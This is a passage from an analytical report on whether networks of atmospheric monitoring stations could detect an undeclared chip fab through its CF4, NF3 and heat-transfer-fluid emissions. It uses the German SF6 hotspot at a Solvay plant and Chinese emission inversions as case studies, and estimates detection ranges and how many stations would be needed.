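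InTEM probably did not overestimate the source. Its best map reproduced the timing of many peaks at Taunus but made the highest ones too small, and it reproduced only 45 percent of the measured pollution events. One reason is that the inversion assumes emissions are constant for three months at a time and spread evenly within each grid cell. Meixner and colleagues conclude that the true emissions could have been higher than their estimates.

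The location was also approximate. The area in the table is about 130 km on each side and includes Stuttgart as well as Heilbronn. Its strongest grid cell emitted 23.4 kg per square kilometre in 2020. If that cell was 25 km across, it accounted for about 15 of the 59 tonnes, so the inversion spread the emissions over several cells even if nearly all the emissions came from a single plant.

Meixner and colleagues reran the inversion without Taunus and Karlsruhe, and then without any German station. The source still appeared, although its location was less accurate and the estimated totals varied more. The nearest station left in the last run was in north-eastern France, about 280 km from the suspected plant. This is the most encouraging result for an AI chip agreement, because neighbouring countries could have noticed the source without Germany's cooperation.

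### A correct total with the wrong sources

Germany reported 132 tonnes of SF6 for 2020, and the inversion gave 112 ± 26 tonnes. Based on these national totals alone, the inventory looked roughly right.

The inventory's total was about right because two large errors cancelled out. The inventory attributed 82 percent of the 2020 emissions, about 108 tonnes, to windows, which left about 24 tonnes for every other source in the country. But InTEM's estimate for the south-western area alone was 59 tonnes. Meixner and colleagues conclude that the inventory overestimated emissions from windows and underestimated those from industry, particularly from making and recycling SF6.

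Something similar could happen under a chip agreement. Suppose a state reports 100 tonnes of CF4 a year from its declared plants, but they emit only 90, and an undeclared fab emits the other 10. The measured total would match the declared one. Only a map of the emissions could reveal the undeclared fab, and only if it was accurate enough to separate the fab from the declared plants.

### Identifying the plant

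Meixner and colleagues found that the hotspot located by the inversion contained the only factory in Europe that produces and recycles SF6, which made the factory a suspected source. They did not name it, but in December 2025 the broadcaster ZDF and the magazine *Der Spiegel* identified it as a plant in Bad Wimpfen, near Heilbronn, owned by the Belgian chemical company Solvay.

Solvay had reported 56 kg of SF6 emissions for 2023, about one five-hundredth of the inversion's estimate. For most years between 2014 and 2022 it had reported exactly 60 kg, noting that it had measured the figure in the first year and calculated it afterwards. Industry Decarbonization points out that those earlier filings looked implausible even without air measurements.

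Solvay reported releasing 310 kg of SF6 in 2024. *Freisetzungen von Schadstoffen durch Tätigkeit* (2025), from the German pollution register, lists the same quantity as the country's total SF6 release to air from plants making basic inorganic chemicals. This is more than five times the previous year's figure but only about a hundredth of 30 tonnes.

At first, the state environment ministry said that the analysis could not conclusively attribute the emissions to a single plant, according to Particle.news' *German regulators target suspected SF6 hotspot near Heilbronn*, a summary of other outlets' reports. However, the ministry had ruled out other SF6 users in the region, and checks at the Solvay site had found releases that the authorities had not known about.

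That caution was reasonable. The inversion's estimates for the area differed by a factor of two, and the area contains several cities, so the inversion did not prove that a particular company was responsible. After talks with Solvay, the Frankfurt scientists and an independent testing institute, regional president Susanne Bay said that the plant had "almost beyond doubt" released drastically more SF6 than reported. The evidence that changed the official position therefore included work at the site as well as the distant measurements.

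### What happened after the discovery

The scientists told the authorities in 2023, according to Industry Decarbonization, or in early 2024, according to Clean Energy Wire's *NGO demands clarity on major industrial greenhouse gas source in southern Germany*, which cites the newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. Either way, well over a year passed before the state of Baden-Württemberg ordered Solvay in November 2025 to monitor its emissions and fix possible leaks.

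German law contributed to the delay. It set no specific limit on SF6, only a combined limit for fluorinated gases, and Clean Energy Wire reports that officials could not legally intervene without clear data on the plant's emissions. Thekla Walker, the state's environment minister, later admitted officials should have moved faster but said specialists who could measure the gas on site had been hard to find, according to Particle.news' *Stuttgart Prosecutors Open Probe Into Suspected SF6 Emissions From Bad Wimpfen Plant*.

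The plant was also difficult to fix because the gas escaped at many points in a complex facility. Solvay said that it had replaced valves, checked for leaks and adjusted its processes, but it contested the orders in court (Particle.news, *Solvay Faces Criminal Complaint as Regulators Enforce SF6 Orders at Bad Wimpfen*). According to a fact sheet from the ministry, emissions in September 2025 were 86 percent below their earlier level but still above the limit that the authorities had set.

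If the earlier level was 30 tonnes a year, about 4 tonnes remained, roughly 75 times what Solvay had reported for 2023. The ministry said it could not order the plant to close, because German law allows this only for an immediate danger to health or a significant immediate danger to the environment. Environmental Action Germany, a campaign group, sued and demanded a temporary shutdown if nothing else would stop the emissions.

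The state and the company then agreed on five months of closely supervised operation until mid-May 2026, with frequent measurements and possible penalties of up to €100,000. Prosecutors in Stuttgart began examining suspected air pollution, without naming a suspect. Particle.news reports these details and adds that early readings had improved but did not meet the requirements under all operating conditions. By February 2026, Germany was debating binding limits on SF6 for the first time, according to Table.Media's *SF₆* (2026).

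The Umweltinstitut München, a campaign group, had protested against the emissions. In late September 2026 it acknowledged that the state had acted but said the leaks were still not fully closed (Spiegelsberger 2026, *Nach Protest gegen Solvay*).

### Comparing the two sources with a fab

Tonnes are a misleading unit for this comparison. Stations measure mole fractions, which depend on the number of molecules, and a tonne of a heavy gas contains fewer molecules than a tonne of a light one. A mole, which is a fixed number of molecules, weighs 137 g for CFC-11, 146 g for SF6, 88 g for CF4 and 71 g for NF3.

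| Source | Tonnes a year | Moles a year | Compared with Fab 8's CF4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 increase in eastern China | 7,000 | 51 million | 490 times |
| German SF6 hotspot, 2020 | 59 | 404,000 | 3.9 times |
| German SF6 hotspot, 2023 | 29 | 199,000 | 1.9 times |
| Fab 8, CF4 | 9.09 | 103,000 | 1 |
| Small fab, CF4 | 1.73 | 20,000 | 0.19 times |
| Fab 8, NF3 | 0.34 | 4,800 | 0.05 times |
| Small fab, NF3 | 0.065 | 900 | 0.01 times |

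The small fab has the same abatement as Fab 8. Its CF4 emissions are about a tenth of the German hotspot's emissions in 2023, and the increase in CFC-11 was about 2,600 times the small fab's CF4 emissions. The gap is much larger for NF3, since even Fab 8's NF3 emissions contain only about a fortieth as many molecules as the hotspot's emissions.

Both sides of the German comparison are uncertain. If Fab 8's CF4 emissions are 2.7 tonnes because little CF4 forms during chamber cleaning, the hotspot in 2023 was more than six times as strong. If they are 10.8 tonnes, the hotspot was only 1.6 times as strong. If the Flexinvert+ estimate for 2021 is right, the hotspot emitted hardly more molecules that year than Fab 8 reports.

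### Could the same network have found a fab?

If Fab 8 stood on the site of the Solvay plant, it would add about 1.5 ppt of CF4 at Karlsruhe and 0.7 ppt at the Taunus Observatory in ordinary weather. A single Medusa sample can detect an increase of about 0.4 ppt, so measurements at the observatory could reveal the fab whenever the wind blew from it, provided that little other CF4 arrived at the same time. The small fab would add about 0.3 ppt at Karlsruhe and 0.13 ppt at Taunus, both below that threshold.

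Instrument noise would not be much worse for CF4 than it was for SF6. Until early 2023, the Taunus Observatory measured SF6 with an electron capture detector, whose precision was up to 1 percent, or about 0.1 ppt. A Medusa's precision for CF4 is 0.13 ppt. But the older instrument took readings far more often, every 20 minutes, while a Medusa measures outside air only 12 to 14 times a day.

The uncertainty of the inversion gives a similar answer. InTEM's estimate for the hotspot in 2023 had an uncertainty of 11 tonnes of SF6, which contains as many molecules as 6.6 tonnes of CF4. Fab 8's 9.1 tonnes would exceed this, but not by much, and the small fab's 1.7 tonnes would be well within it. This comparison is rough, because a weaker source would probably have a smaller uncertainty and a region with more CF4 would have a larger one.

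The main obstacle is that most of the 22 sites do not measure CF4. Only the six AGAGE stations in Europe have a Medusa, and five of them are in Ireland, Britain, Switzerland, Italy and Svalbard. Electron capture detectors respond strongly to SF6 but hardly at all to CF4. Karlsruhe, the station closest to the Solvay plant, collects air in flasks, which a laboratory analyses for SF6. To repeat the German success with CF4, the operators would have to install a Medusa at many more stations, or at least send their flasks to a laboratory that has one.

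Even that might be too little to detect reliably in flask samples. An and colleagues give a precision of 1 percent for CF4 in their Chinese flask samples, and at that precision Fab 8's 1.5 ppt at Karlsruhe would be less than twice the noise. One high sample would not be conclusive, but several from the same wind direction might be.

### Why both sources stood out

The size of the emissions was only part of the reason either source was found. The CFC-11 also stood out because of the ban. Eastern China was already emitting 6,400 tonnes a year before the increase, but this came from old stocks that could only run down, so no innocent explanation fitted the rise well. By contrast, CF4 and NF3 are legal, and their emissions could rise because a new declared fab opened or an existing one changed its production.

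SF6 still had legal uses in Germany, so a high reading there was not suspicious in itself. The hotspot stood out because the known sources were small and scattered, while the measurements placed, on average, 37 percent of Germany's SF6 emissions in one corner of the country. Fab 8 would account for the same share of a country's CF4 emissions only if the whole country emitted about 25 tonnes a year. South Korea emitted about 360 tonnes in 2015, and China emitted thousands.

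There may well be countries or regions where CF4 emissions are that low. A fab there would be fairly easy to detect if neighbouring countries had good monitoring stations. But a state planning to cheat could anticipate this and would do better to build near existing factories, whose emissions would help mask the fab's. The Solvay plant had no nearby factories to mask its emissions in this way.

There were also unusually few possible sources. Once the inversion had narrowed the search to an area 130 km across, Europe's only SF6 factory was an obvious candidate. Solvay's plant had permits, its neighbours knew what it made, and it was listed in the pollution register, though the entry understated its emissions. The case therefore shows that a network can catch a declared plant that under-reports its emissions, which would be useful under a chip agreement too. It is weaker evidence that a network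 could find a plant missing from every list.

The Chinese foam makers were more like an undeclared fab in this respect, since they were breaking a treaty and had good reason to hide it. Investigators identified individual foam makers by talking to companies, 18 of which admitted it. Air monitoring did not identify any of them. Investigators looking for a secret fab would have far fewer people to ask, and its security would probably be much tighter than a foam workshop's.

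Enforcing a chip agreement would also require a faster response. About five years passed between the unusual readings at Taunus and the state's orders to Solvay, even though Germany had independent scientists, a free press and regulators who could enter the site. In that time, the small fab described earlier could make chips equivalent to about 450,000 H100s. The parties to an agreement could shorten the delay by deciding in advance how strong a signal justifies an inspection, but inspectors would still need to know which site to inspect.

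## Telling a hidden fab from declared fabs and other industries

Air measurements alone could not pick out one hidden fab among China's other sources. The uncertainty in China's total CF4 emissions is as large as the CF4 emissions of about 65 fabs like Fab 8, and the uncertainty for NF3 is as large as the NF3 emissions of about 400 such fabs. In a country with no smelters, chip factories or display factories, the same measurements would be stronger evidence of a hidden fab, because hardly anything there should emit these gases.

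### What else emits each gas

Apart from fabs, the main sources of NF3 are display and solar-cell factories. A display factory can use a lot of the gas because it coats glass sheets of several square metres. According to *Increases in Global and East Asian Nitrogen Trifluoride (NF3) Emissions*, growing demand for electronics, especially flat panel displays, will probably increase emissions further.

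China makes about 60 percent of the world's aluminium, and Püschel and colleagues attribute about 75 percent of its CF4 emissions to smelters. They cite estimates by the International Aluminium Institute, a trade body, that Chinese smelters' CF4 emissions rose from 3,500 tonnes in 2019 to 6,700 tonnes in 2023. That increase equals the emissions of 350 Fab 8s. Püschel and colleagues' inversion does not show this increase, probably because they had few Chinese measurements for 2022 and 2023.

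The inversion does show a drop of about 20 percent in China's CF4 emissions in 2019, as do two other studies based on air measurements. Aluminium production fell by only 4 percent that year. Püschel and colleagues found no good explanation and cannot exclude an error in the inversion. Analysts are unlikely to notice a change of nine tonnes if they cannot explain a change of well over 1,000 tonnes.

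Rare-earth producers use a process similar to aluminium smelting. An and colleagues think these producers may emit relatively little CF4, but had no industry data to check this.

An and colleagues found some of China's highest C2F6 emissions around the Yangtze River Delta, which has many chip and display factories. They also found substantial emissions in the north-west, where smelting is the main source.

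Chip manufacturing is a minor source of SF6 emissions in China. *Sustained growth of sulfur hexafluoride emissions in China inferred from atmospheric observations* (An, Prinn and colleagues, 2024) compared each province's emissions with its industries. Emissions correlated strongly with the electricity a province generated and used (0.83) and barely with its magnesium production (0.11). The paper cites an inventory that ranks semiconductor manufacturing fourth among SF6 sources, after the power industry, medical uses and magnesium.

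### China's totals, counted in fabs

The best estimates for China come from stations inside the country. For CF4, C2F6 and SF6, An and colleagues used nine stations of the China Meteorological Administration, spread from the far north-west to the south coast. Only one, Shangdianzi near Beijing, measured the air about every two hours. Most of the others collected one flask of air a week. *Nitrogen Trifluoride Emissions in China from 2017 to 2021* (Weng, An and colleagues, 2024) also used nine Chinese stations and a similar inversion.

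The table gives their results for 2021, in tonnes. The last two columns show half the width of each range divided by the emissions of one fab. The small fab has the same abatement as Fab 8.

| Gas | China's emissions (range) | Uncertainty in Fab 8s | Uncertainty in small fabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NF3 | 1,410 (1,280–1,550) | 400 | 2,100 |
| CF4 | 8,300 (7,700–8,900) | 65 | 350 |
| C2F6 | 1,320 (1,240–1,400) | 1,000 | 5,000 |
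| SF6 | 5,100 (4,800–5,400) | 60,000 | 330,000 |

The ranges for CF4, C2F6 and SF6 are 68 percent intervals, so each true value has roughly a one in three chance of lying outside its range. Analysts could be confident of an excess only if it were two or three times as large as the table suggests.

The old-fashioned fab described earlier, with no abatement, would release 4.2 tonnes of C2F6 a year. It would take 19 such fabs to equal the uncertainty, rather than 1,000, so a single one would still be too small to detect.

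A finer map does not solve the problem either. An and colleagues mapped CF4 and C2F6 emissions from China and the countries around it, dividing the map into 150 regions. Even if all 150 had been in China, the average region would have emitted 55 tonnes of CF4 a year, six times as much as Fab 8.

China's emissions also change quickly. Its CF4 emissions grew by an average of 400 tonnes a year between 2012 and 2021, equivalent to adding 44 Fab 8s every year. Its NF3 emissions rose by 650 tonnes between 2017 and 2020, according to Weng and colleagues, but by only 460 tonnes between 2017 and 2021, so they apparently fell by about 190 tonnes between 2020 and 2021, which is more than 500 Fab 8s emit in a year.

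Other studies give similar totals, but the differences between them are also large compared with a fab's emissions. For NF3 in 2021, *Increases in Global and East Asian Nitrogen Trifluoride (NF3) Emissions* gives 1,530 ± 200 tonnes for China and Taiwan together, based on eight stations in the AGAGE network. For SF6 in 2021, Vojta, Plach and colleagues estimate 5,160 tonnes in *A global re-analysis of regionally resolved emissions and atmospheric mole fractions*, only 60 tonnes more than An and colleagues' estimate. Püschel and colleagues put China's average emissions for 2018 to 2023 at 8,300 ± 800 tonnes of CF4 and 1,460 ± 190 tonnes of C2F6, though they used many of the same Chinese measurements.

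The newest inventory, *China's growing halogenated gas emissions and banks over 1980‒2024* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026), calculates emissions from industrial activity, including the production of solar cells, displays, rare earths and the gases themselves. It puts China's emissions of fully fluorinated gases, the group that contains all four gases discussed here, at 306 ± 99 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent. Fab 8's CF4 emissions are about 0.07 million tonnes on the same scale. The inventory is useful for climate policy, but its uncertainty is more than 1,000 times Fab 8's CF4 emissions, which is too large to reveal a hidden fab of that kind.

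### Countries with less industry

A smaller industry does not guarantee a smaller uncertainty. The table gives Püschel and colleagues' results in tonnes a year for 2018 to 2023, except for the US CF4 figure, which covers 2006 to 2023.

| Region | CF4 | CF4 uncertainty in Fab 8s | C2F6 | C2F6 uncertainty in Fab 8s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8,300 ± 800 | 90 | 1,460 ± 190 | 2,300 |
| South and Southeast Asia | 3,390 ± 1,260 | 140 | 420 ± 360 | 4,400 |
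| United States | 370 ± 160 | 18 | 90 ± 30 | 370 |
| European Union | 250 ± 290 | 32 | 60 ± 80 | 1,000 |

South and Southeast Asia emit less than half as much CF4 as China, but the uncertainty is larger because the region has no stations. The European Union has many stations, but the uncertainty in its estimate is still larger than the estimate itself. North Korea is also hard to measure from outside. The uncertainty in Gosan's estimate of its 2015 CF4 emissions equals the emissions of almost 30 Fab 8s.

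The answer could be different for a small country with good stations around it and no other industries that emit CF4 or NF3. Its expected emissions of both gases would be close to zero, so analysts would only need to show that air repeatedly picks up one of them while crossing the country, without accurately estimating the national total. In ordinary weather, this would work up to about 200 km from Fab 8 and about 40 km from the small fab.

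A foreign smelter upwind could still confuse the result, so analysts would have to rely on days when the wind came from another direction.

NF3 would be stronger evidence than CF4, since no smelter emits it, but to detect it the station would have to be within about 20 km of Fab 8, or 60 km of a small fab without abatement.

Püschel and colleagues' inversion places emissions of CF4 and C2F6 near Dublin, although an earlier study reported that an electronics manufacturer there had stopped emitting C2F6 by 2012. They also find high emissions near Chicago, where they know of no matching factory.

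Neither result is good evidence of a hidden factory. The inversion starts from a map that may allocate emissions by population, at least in the United States, so a large city can look like a source before any measurements are used. Before accusing another state of hiding a fab, a state would have to show that the source still appears when the inversion starts from a different map.

### Subtracting what states declare

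Measured emissions always exceed reported emissions by a large amount, even without a hidden fab. This would be a problem for an agreement that required every declared plant to report its emissions so that analysts could subtract the total from measured emissions and investigate the difference.

| Gas and place | Reported emissions as a share of measured emissions |
|---|---|
| CF4, China | 34–41% |
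| C2F6, China | 23–28% |
| SF6, United States | about 50% |
| HFC-23, world | about 20% |

The Chinese shares come from An and colleagues, who compared their results with the government's reports to the United Nations. Vojta and colleagues found that measured US emissions of SF6 averaged twice the reported emissions between 2005 and 2021. Püschel and colleagues' global totals for CF4 and C2F6 are 2.6 and 3.1 times those in EDGAR, a widely used European inventory.

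If China's reports covered the same share of its CF4 in 2021, they would leave about 5,000 tonnes unexplained, more than 500 times Fab 8's emissions. An agreement that treated every unexplained excess as a sign of cheating would therefore trigger an alarm immediately and every year after that.

The history of NF3 also suggests caution. Before 2008, estimates put the amount of NF3 in the air at less than 1,200 tonnes. Scientists then measured it and found that the air had held 4,200 tonnes in 2006, according to PV Tech's *NASA warns increase in nitrogen trifluoride (NF3) in atmosphere*. Poor estimates are the most likely explanation for the difference.

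An excess of HFC-23, a refrigerant by-product, suggests a breach because the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol requires states to destroy the gas as far as practicable. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* puts global emissions in 2023 at five times what states had reported for 2021. Eastern China alone still emitted 5,600 ± 700 tonnes. An excess of CF4 would be much weaker evidence of cheating because CF4 is legal to emit.

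A change in the gap is hard to attribute to a new source unless the gap is usually steady. If a country always reported 40 percent of its CF4, a sudden drop to 39 percent might mean a new source. The share China reported moved between 34 and 41 percent within a few years. Seven percentage points of 8,300 tonnes is about 580 tonnes, or as much as 64 Fab 8s would emit.

Better inventories would help more. A recent Chinese inventory by Guo and colleagues was only about 6 percent below the CF4 emissions An and colleagues measured in 2019, and 18 percent below the measured C2F6, so the large gaps in official reports are not inevitable. Official reports of China's SF6 emissions have come closer to the measurements since 2014, perhaps because the government has better data on how much gas each industry uses. But even 6 percent of China's CF4 emissions is about 500 tonnes, as much as 55 plants like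 Fab 8 would emit.

China and South Korea would also have to start submitting annual NF3 figures to the United Nations. Japan already submits them, but its figures are lower than independent estimates based on either industrial data or air measurements.

Even if air measurements were perfect, a country's declared plants might report their combined CF4 emissions only to within 10 percent. For the small fab's 1.7 tonnes a year to be twice that reporting error, the declared plants together could emit no more than about 9 tonnes a year, roughly what Fab 8 alone reports. Subtracting reported emissions from measured ones could therefore work in a country with one declared fab and no smelters, but in almost no country with a larger industry.

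### The unexplained NF3 in northern China

Weng and colleagues found substantial NF3 emissions in the Pearl and Yangtze River Deltas and in Hubei, where established chip industries could account for some of them. They also found large emissions farther north, in Hebei, Henan and Shandong. An agreement's inspectors would have to interpret results like this, since NF3 has few uses outside electronics.

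Factories that make NF3 are a good candidate. *Current status and prospects of fluorinated electronic special gases* (Wu and Cui, 2025), a survey of the Chinese industry, lists the main producers and their sites. The largest, Peric, could make 12,000 tonnes a year in 2023, at Handan in Hebei and Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Feiyuan could make 2,000 tonnes at Zibo in Shandong. Together the two companies had two-thirds of China's capacity of 21,000 tonnes.

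The link to Henan is weaker. Haohua Gas, which could also make 2,000 tonnes of NF3 a year, has a production base at Luoyang in Henan, according to the trade association SEMI's company profile, *Haohua Gas Co.,Ltd*. But the profile does not say that the NF3 is made there, and Wu and Cui give the NF3 site as Zigong, in Sichuan.

Chinese producers make NF3 by passing an electric current through a molten salt, then purify the gas and fill it into cylinders. Some gas could escape at any of these steps. If Peric and Feiyuan ran at full capacity and lost 1 percent of their output, they would release 140 tonnes a year, as much as 410 Fab 8s would emit. The NF3 plant in Ulsan, South Korea, may be a precedent for such leaks.

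Wu and Cui put China's demand for NF3 at about 16,000 tonnes in 2021, so the measured emissions equal about 9 percent of the gas used. Fab 8's filing implies that it used about 113 tonnes and released 0.3 percent. Chinese users would therefore have to release a larger share, on average, than the roughly 5 percent that Fab 8 would have released without any abatement.

That is possible if many of them clean with a plasma inside the chamber rather than a remote one. Leaks from the producers would also explain it. The comparison is rough because it relies on an industry figure for demand and on Fab 8's calculated emissions.

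Display factories, solar factories and declared fabs in the three provinces could have emitted part of the NF3, and the inversion may have put some emissions in the wrong province. Undeclared fabs are a poor explanation for most of the NF3. If fabs like Fab 8 released 140 tonnes of NF3, they would also release about 3,700 tonnes of CF4, nearly half of China's total. Fabs without abatement would release much less CF4 for each tonne of NF3, but it would take about 25 of them, each the size of Fab 8, to release 140 tonnes of NF3.

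Several kinds of evidence could settle the question:

- **Other gases in the same air.** NF3 from a gas producer would probably come with much less CF4 than NF3 from a fab. The test would work best away from smelters, which add CF4 of their own.
- **Timing.** Wu and Cui expect China's NF3 capacity to grow from 21,000 tonnes in 2023 to 46,300 tonnes in 2025, and Peric's to reach 18,750 tonnes. If the producers are responsible, emissions near their plants should rise as production grows and fall when a plant stops for maintenance.
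- **Measurements around the plants.** Instruments upwind and downwind of Handan and Zibo could show directly how much each plant adds.
- **Production records.** Inspectors could compare the NF3 a plant made with the amount it sold and stored. But to notice a loss of 1 percent, they would have to know all three quantities to better than 1 percent.

Suppose this work showed that the producers released 140 tonnes a year, give or take 10 percent. Inspectors could then attribute most of the northern NF3 to the producers, but they still couldn't rule out a hidden fab, because the uncertainty of 14 tonnes a year would equal the emissions of about 40 Fab 8s.

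### Why the usual fingerprint fails

Researchers often use the ratio of C2F6 to CF4 to tell smelters from electronics factories. Püschel and colleagues take their ratios from Kim and colleagues, who measured plumes in the late 2000s. Australian smelters released about 0.10 kg of C2F6 for each kilogram of CF4, while electronics factories in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan released 0.40 ± 0.19 kg.

If all the CF4 and C2F6 comes from these two industries, two measured totals are enough to calculate each one's share:

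*CF4 from electronics = (total C2F6 − 0.10 × total CF4) ÷ (0.40 − 0.10)*

For China in 2018 to 2023, this gives (1,460 − 830) ÷ 0.30, or 2,100 tonnes of CF4 from electronics. The other 6,200 tonnes, about 75 percent of the total, come from smelters.

The result depends heavily on the ratio for electronics. Electronics accounts for 15 percent of China's CF4 if the true ratio is 0.59, the top of the range, and 69 percent if it is 0.21, the bottom. The difference is about 4,400 tonnes, almost 500 times Fab 8's emissions.

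Modern fabs may fall outside the range. GlobalFoundries reported 0.082 tonnes of C2F6 and 9.09 tonnes of CF4 for Fab 8, a C2F6-to-CF4 ratio of 0.009. Putting these numbers into the formula gives −2.8 tonnes of CF4 from electronics and 11.8 tonnes from smelters. Adding Fab 8 to a region would therefore lower the estimate of CF4 emissions from its chip industry and raise the estimate for its smelters.

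| Source | C2F6 per kg of CF4 (kg) |
|---|---|
| Smelters, late 2000s | 0.10 |
| Electronics factories, late 2000s | 0.40 |
| Chinese smelters, industry estimate for 2023 | 0.03 |
| All sources in South Korea, 2018–2023 | 0.05 |
| All sources in Taiwan, 2018–2023 | 0.23 |
| All sources in Japan, 2018–2023 | 0.6 |
| Fab 8, as reported | 0.009 |
| Fab 8, without abatement | 0.16 |
| Old-fashioned fab, without abatement | 1.1 |

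Fab 8's ratio is as uncertain as the emissions estimates used to calculate it. But even with the lowest estimate of its CF4 emissions, 2.7 tonnes, the ratio would be 0.03, well below the usual value for smelters.

Measurements from South Korea support the same conclusion. The country has no active smelters, so its ratio should be close to 0.4. It was 0.41 from 2006 to 2011 but only 0.05 from 2018 to 2023. Püschel and colleagues suggest that chipmakers there stopped using C2F6 but continued to use CF4. Ratios in Japan and Taiwan also fell, but by less.

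A high ratio can still be informative. An and colleagues found an average of 0.28 in eastern China, compared with about 0.1 in the west, which fits the known locations of electronics factories and smelters. Püschel and colleagues find a similar pattern along the US west coast. A high ratio in a place with no declared electronics plants would deserve attention, especially because an old-fashioned fab might produce one, but it would not be conclusive. The same inversion gives ratios above 0.25 near smelters in Romania and Slovenia. A low ratio is weak evidence either way, because both smelters and modern fabs can produce one.

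NF3 is a better marker for distinguishing a fab from a smelter. If a plume contains both NF3 and CF4, at least part of it probably comes from electronics manufacturing. But Fab 8 releases about 21 molecules of CF4 for each molecule of NF3, so this test would work only at short range. The test also would not distinguish a fab from a display factory.

Some etching gases are more closely tied to chips. Wu and Cui describe hexafluorobutadiene (C4F6) as a gas for etching the tall stacks of memory cells in modern flash chips. Fab 8 released less than 3 kg of it in 2024, which would add about 0.0004 ppt at 30 km. It also released 20 kg of fluoromethane, another etching gas, which would add about 0.016 ppt. Both increases are too small to be useful, except perhaps very close to the fab. Octafluorocyclobutane is also an etching gas, but factories that make non-stick coatings release it as a by-product,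 and Fab 8 emitted only 11 kg.

### Heat-transfer fluids as a marker

A fab's heat-transfer fluids could be more useful. Fab 8 lost 4.7 tonnes of them in 2024, about 14 times its NF3 emissions by weight. Their molecules are heavier, though, so the difference in ppt is much smaller. The table gives results from the same box model as before for the three fluids with the largest losses.

| Substance | Fab 8's release (tonnes) | Rise 30 km away (ppt) |
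|---|---|---|
| Perfluorotripropylamine | 2.12 | 0.10 |
| FC-40 (C12F27N) | 1.49 | 0.06 |
| HFE-7500 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| NF3, for comparison | 0.34 | 0.12 |

These fluids have two advantages over NF3. Their baselines are probably much lower, so a small rise would stand out more. Better exhaust abatement would also probably not stop them.

Chemists can measure them in ordinary air. In 2013, chemists at the University of Toronto reported finding perfluorotributylamine, which has the same chemical formula as FC-40, in the city's air at about 0.2 ppt. Fab 8 would add nearly a third of that amount to the air 30 km away.

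A search for fabs would need an instrument that measures such fluids routinely. They are much less volatile than CF4, so some might stick to the driers or tubing of a Medusa. The station would also need calibration standards for each fluid. If an instrument could measure perfluorotripropylamine with a precision of 0.01 ppt, it could detect Fab 8 from about 100 km away and the small fab from about 20 km. For the small fab, that is half the distance at which CF4 could be detected. But if the operator destroyed 99 percent of the exhaust gases, CF4 would be detectable only within 10 km, and the fluid would be the better marker.

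Companies also use fluorinated liquids outside fabs to test and cool other electronic equipment, including some servers. An unexplained plume might come from a data centre, which could also interest inspectors, but for a different reason. Fabs also differ in which fluids they use and how much they lose. A state that knew about the method could switch to another coolant or repair its leaks, which would also save money on expensive fluid.

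It would make sense to test these fluids as markers at declared fabs before relying on them. Air samples from a few kilometres downwind could show whether the fluids are present in roughly the amounts that companies report. Samples from near display factories, smelters and data centres could show how specific the fluids are to fabs.

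## Denser networks and measurements near a suspected site

A network able to detect Fab 8's CF4 anywhere in a country the size of China would need about 125 stations. Detecting the small fab would take about 3,000. Checking one suspected site is much easier. Twenty flasks of air might be enough, but somebody would have to fill half of them within a kilometre or two of the building.

### Where the stations are and who controls them

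Most of the stations that measure CF4 are in North America, Europe and China. Püschel and colleagues used 11 AGAGE stations, nine stations of the China Meteorological Administration, and 29 mainly North American sites where the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) collects air in flasks. These stations are not very sensitive to emissions from Africa, South America or India, and none is in South or Southeast Asia.

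Monitoring of other gases has the same gap. AGAGE cannot estimate HFC-23 emissions from India, Russia or the parts of China outside the east, according to Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes 23 percent of the world's 2024 emissions of CFC-12, a banned refrigerant, to China. Nobody has traced the other 77 percent to particular countries.

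No single government controls AGAGE. South Korea's research foundation supports Gosan, for example, and the Norwegian Environment Agency pays for the measurements on Svalbard. But Inside Climate News reports that NASA at least partly funds five of the network's 16 stations, and in May 2025 the Trump administration asked Congress to halve the budget of the NASA division responsible.

The Chinese government's stations matter most for monitoring China, but their published CF4 measurements stop in 2021. Chinese scientists have continued to measure similar gases. For example, Ma and colleagues used 6,814 measurements of CFC-12 that three Chinese stations made in 2024. An agreement could not depend on China publishing CF4 measurements, or publishing them in time. In 2024 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed only to share monitoring data voluntarily.

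Those parties are trying to fill the gaps. In 2021 they asked for a study of missing coverage, and by 2024 they were evaluating sites, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch*. The Ozone Secretariat's *Enhancing the regional atmospheric monitoring of substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol* (2026) lists ten locations for new stations, including one in southern Asia and one in Viet Nam. By July 2026, Brazil, South Africa and Viet Nam had expressed interest in hosting a station.

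These stations would do little to expose a fab. The Secretariat, the UN office that serves the Montreal Protocol, draws circles of 500 and 1,000 km around each location to show roughly which region a station there could sample. Even Fab 8 would add only 0.16 ppt of CF4 at 500 km. A new station also might not measure CF4, because the Protocol does not control it.

The funding rules are a more useful model. In June 2026 the Protocol's Multilateral Fund set aside $9.25 million for three pilot stations, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision taken by the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2026). The host government must promise open data, and under the draft contract it must return the equipment if the station stops publishing data. That might not deter a state with a hidden fab, since it would want the station gone.

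### How many stations a country would need

The estimate below rests on these assumptions:

- The weather is ordinary, with the same wind and mixing height as in the box model.
- The stations form a square grid, and no place is farther from the nearest station than the distance at which it can detect the fab. The spacing is then 1.4 times that range.
- Every station has a Medusa with AGAGE's usual precision.
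- The fab emits steadily, and no other source of CF4 lies upwind.

The number of stations follows from the area to be covered:

*stations = area ÷ (2 × range²)*

The table uses a threshold of 0.4 ppt, which allows only for instrument noise, and Püschel and colleagues' threshold of 2.0 ppt, which also allows for model error. An area of 10 million square kilometres is slightly larger than China or the United States.

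| Fab and threshold | Range | Spacing | Stations for 10 million km² | For Germany | For North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fab 8, 0.4 ppt | 200 km | 280 km | 125 | 5 | 2 |
| Fab 8, 2.0 ppt | 40 km | 57 km | 3,000 | 110 | 40 |
| Small fab, 0.4 ppt | 40 km | 57 km | 3,000 | 110 | 40 |
| Small fab, 2.0 ppt | 8 km | 11 km | 80,000 | 2,800 | 900 |

Halving the range quadruples the number of stations needed, so the small fab is much harder to cover. The wind would also carry the plume to the nearest station on only about a dozen days a year. At the higher threshold, analysts would need nine such days to reduce the error to a third of the signal, so detection would take about nine months.

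Meixner and colleagues used eight German sites, more than the five needed for Fab 8 at the lower threshold, but most of the German sites cannot measure CF4.

### What a network would cost

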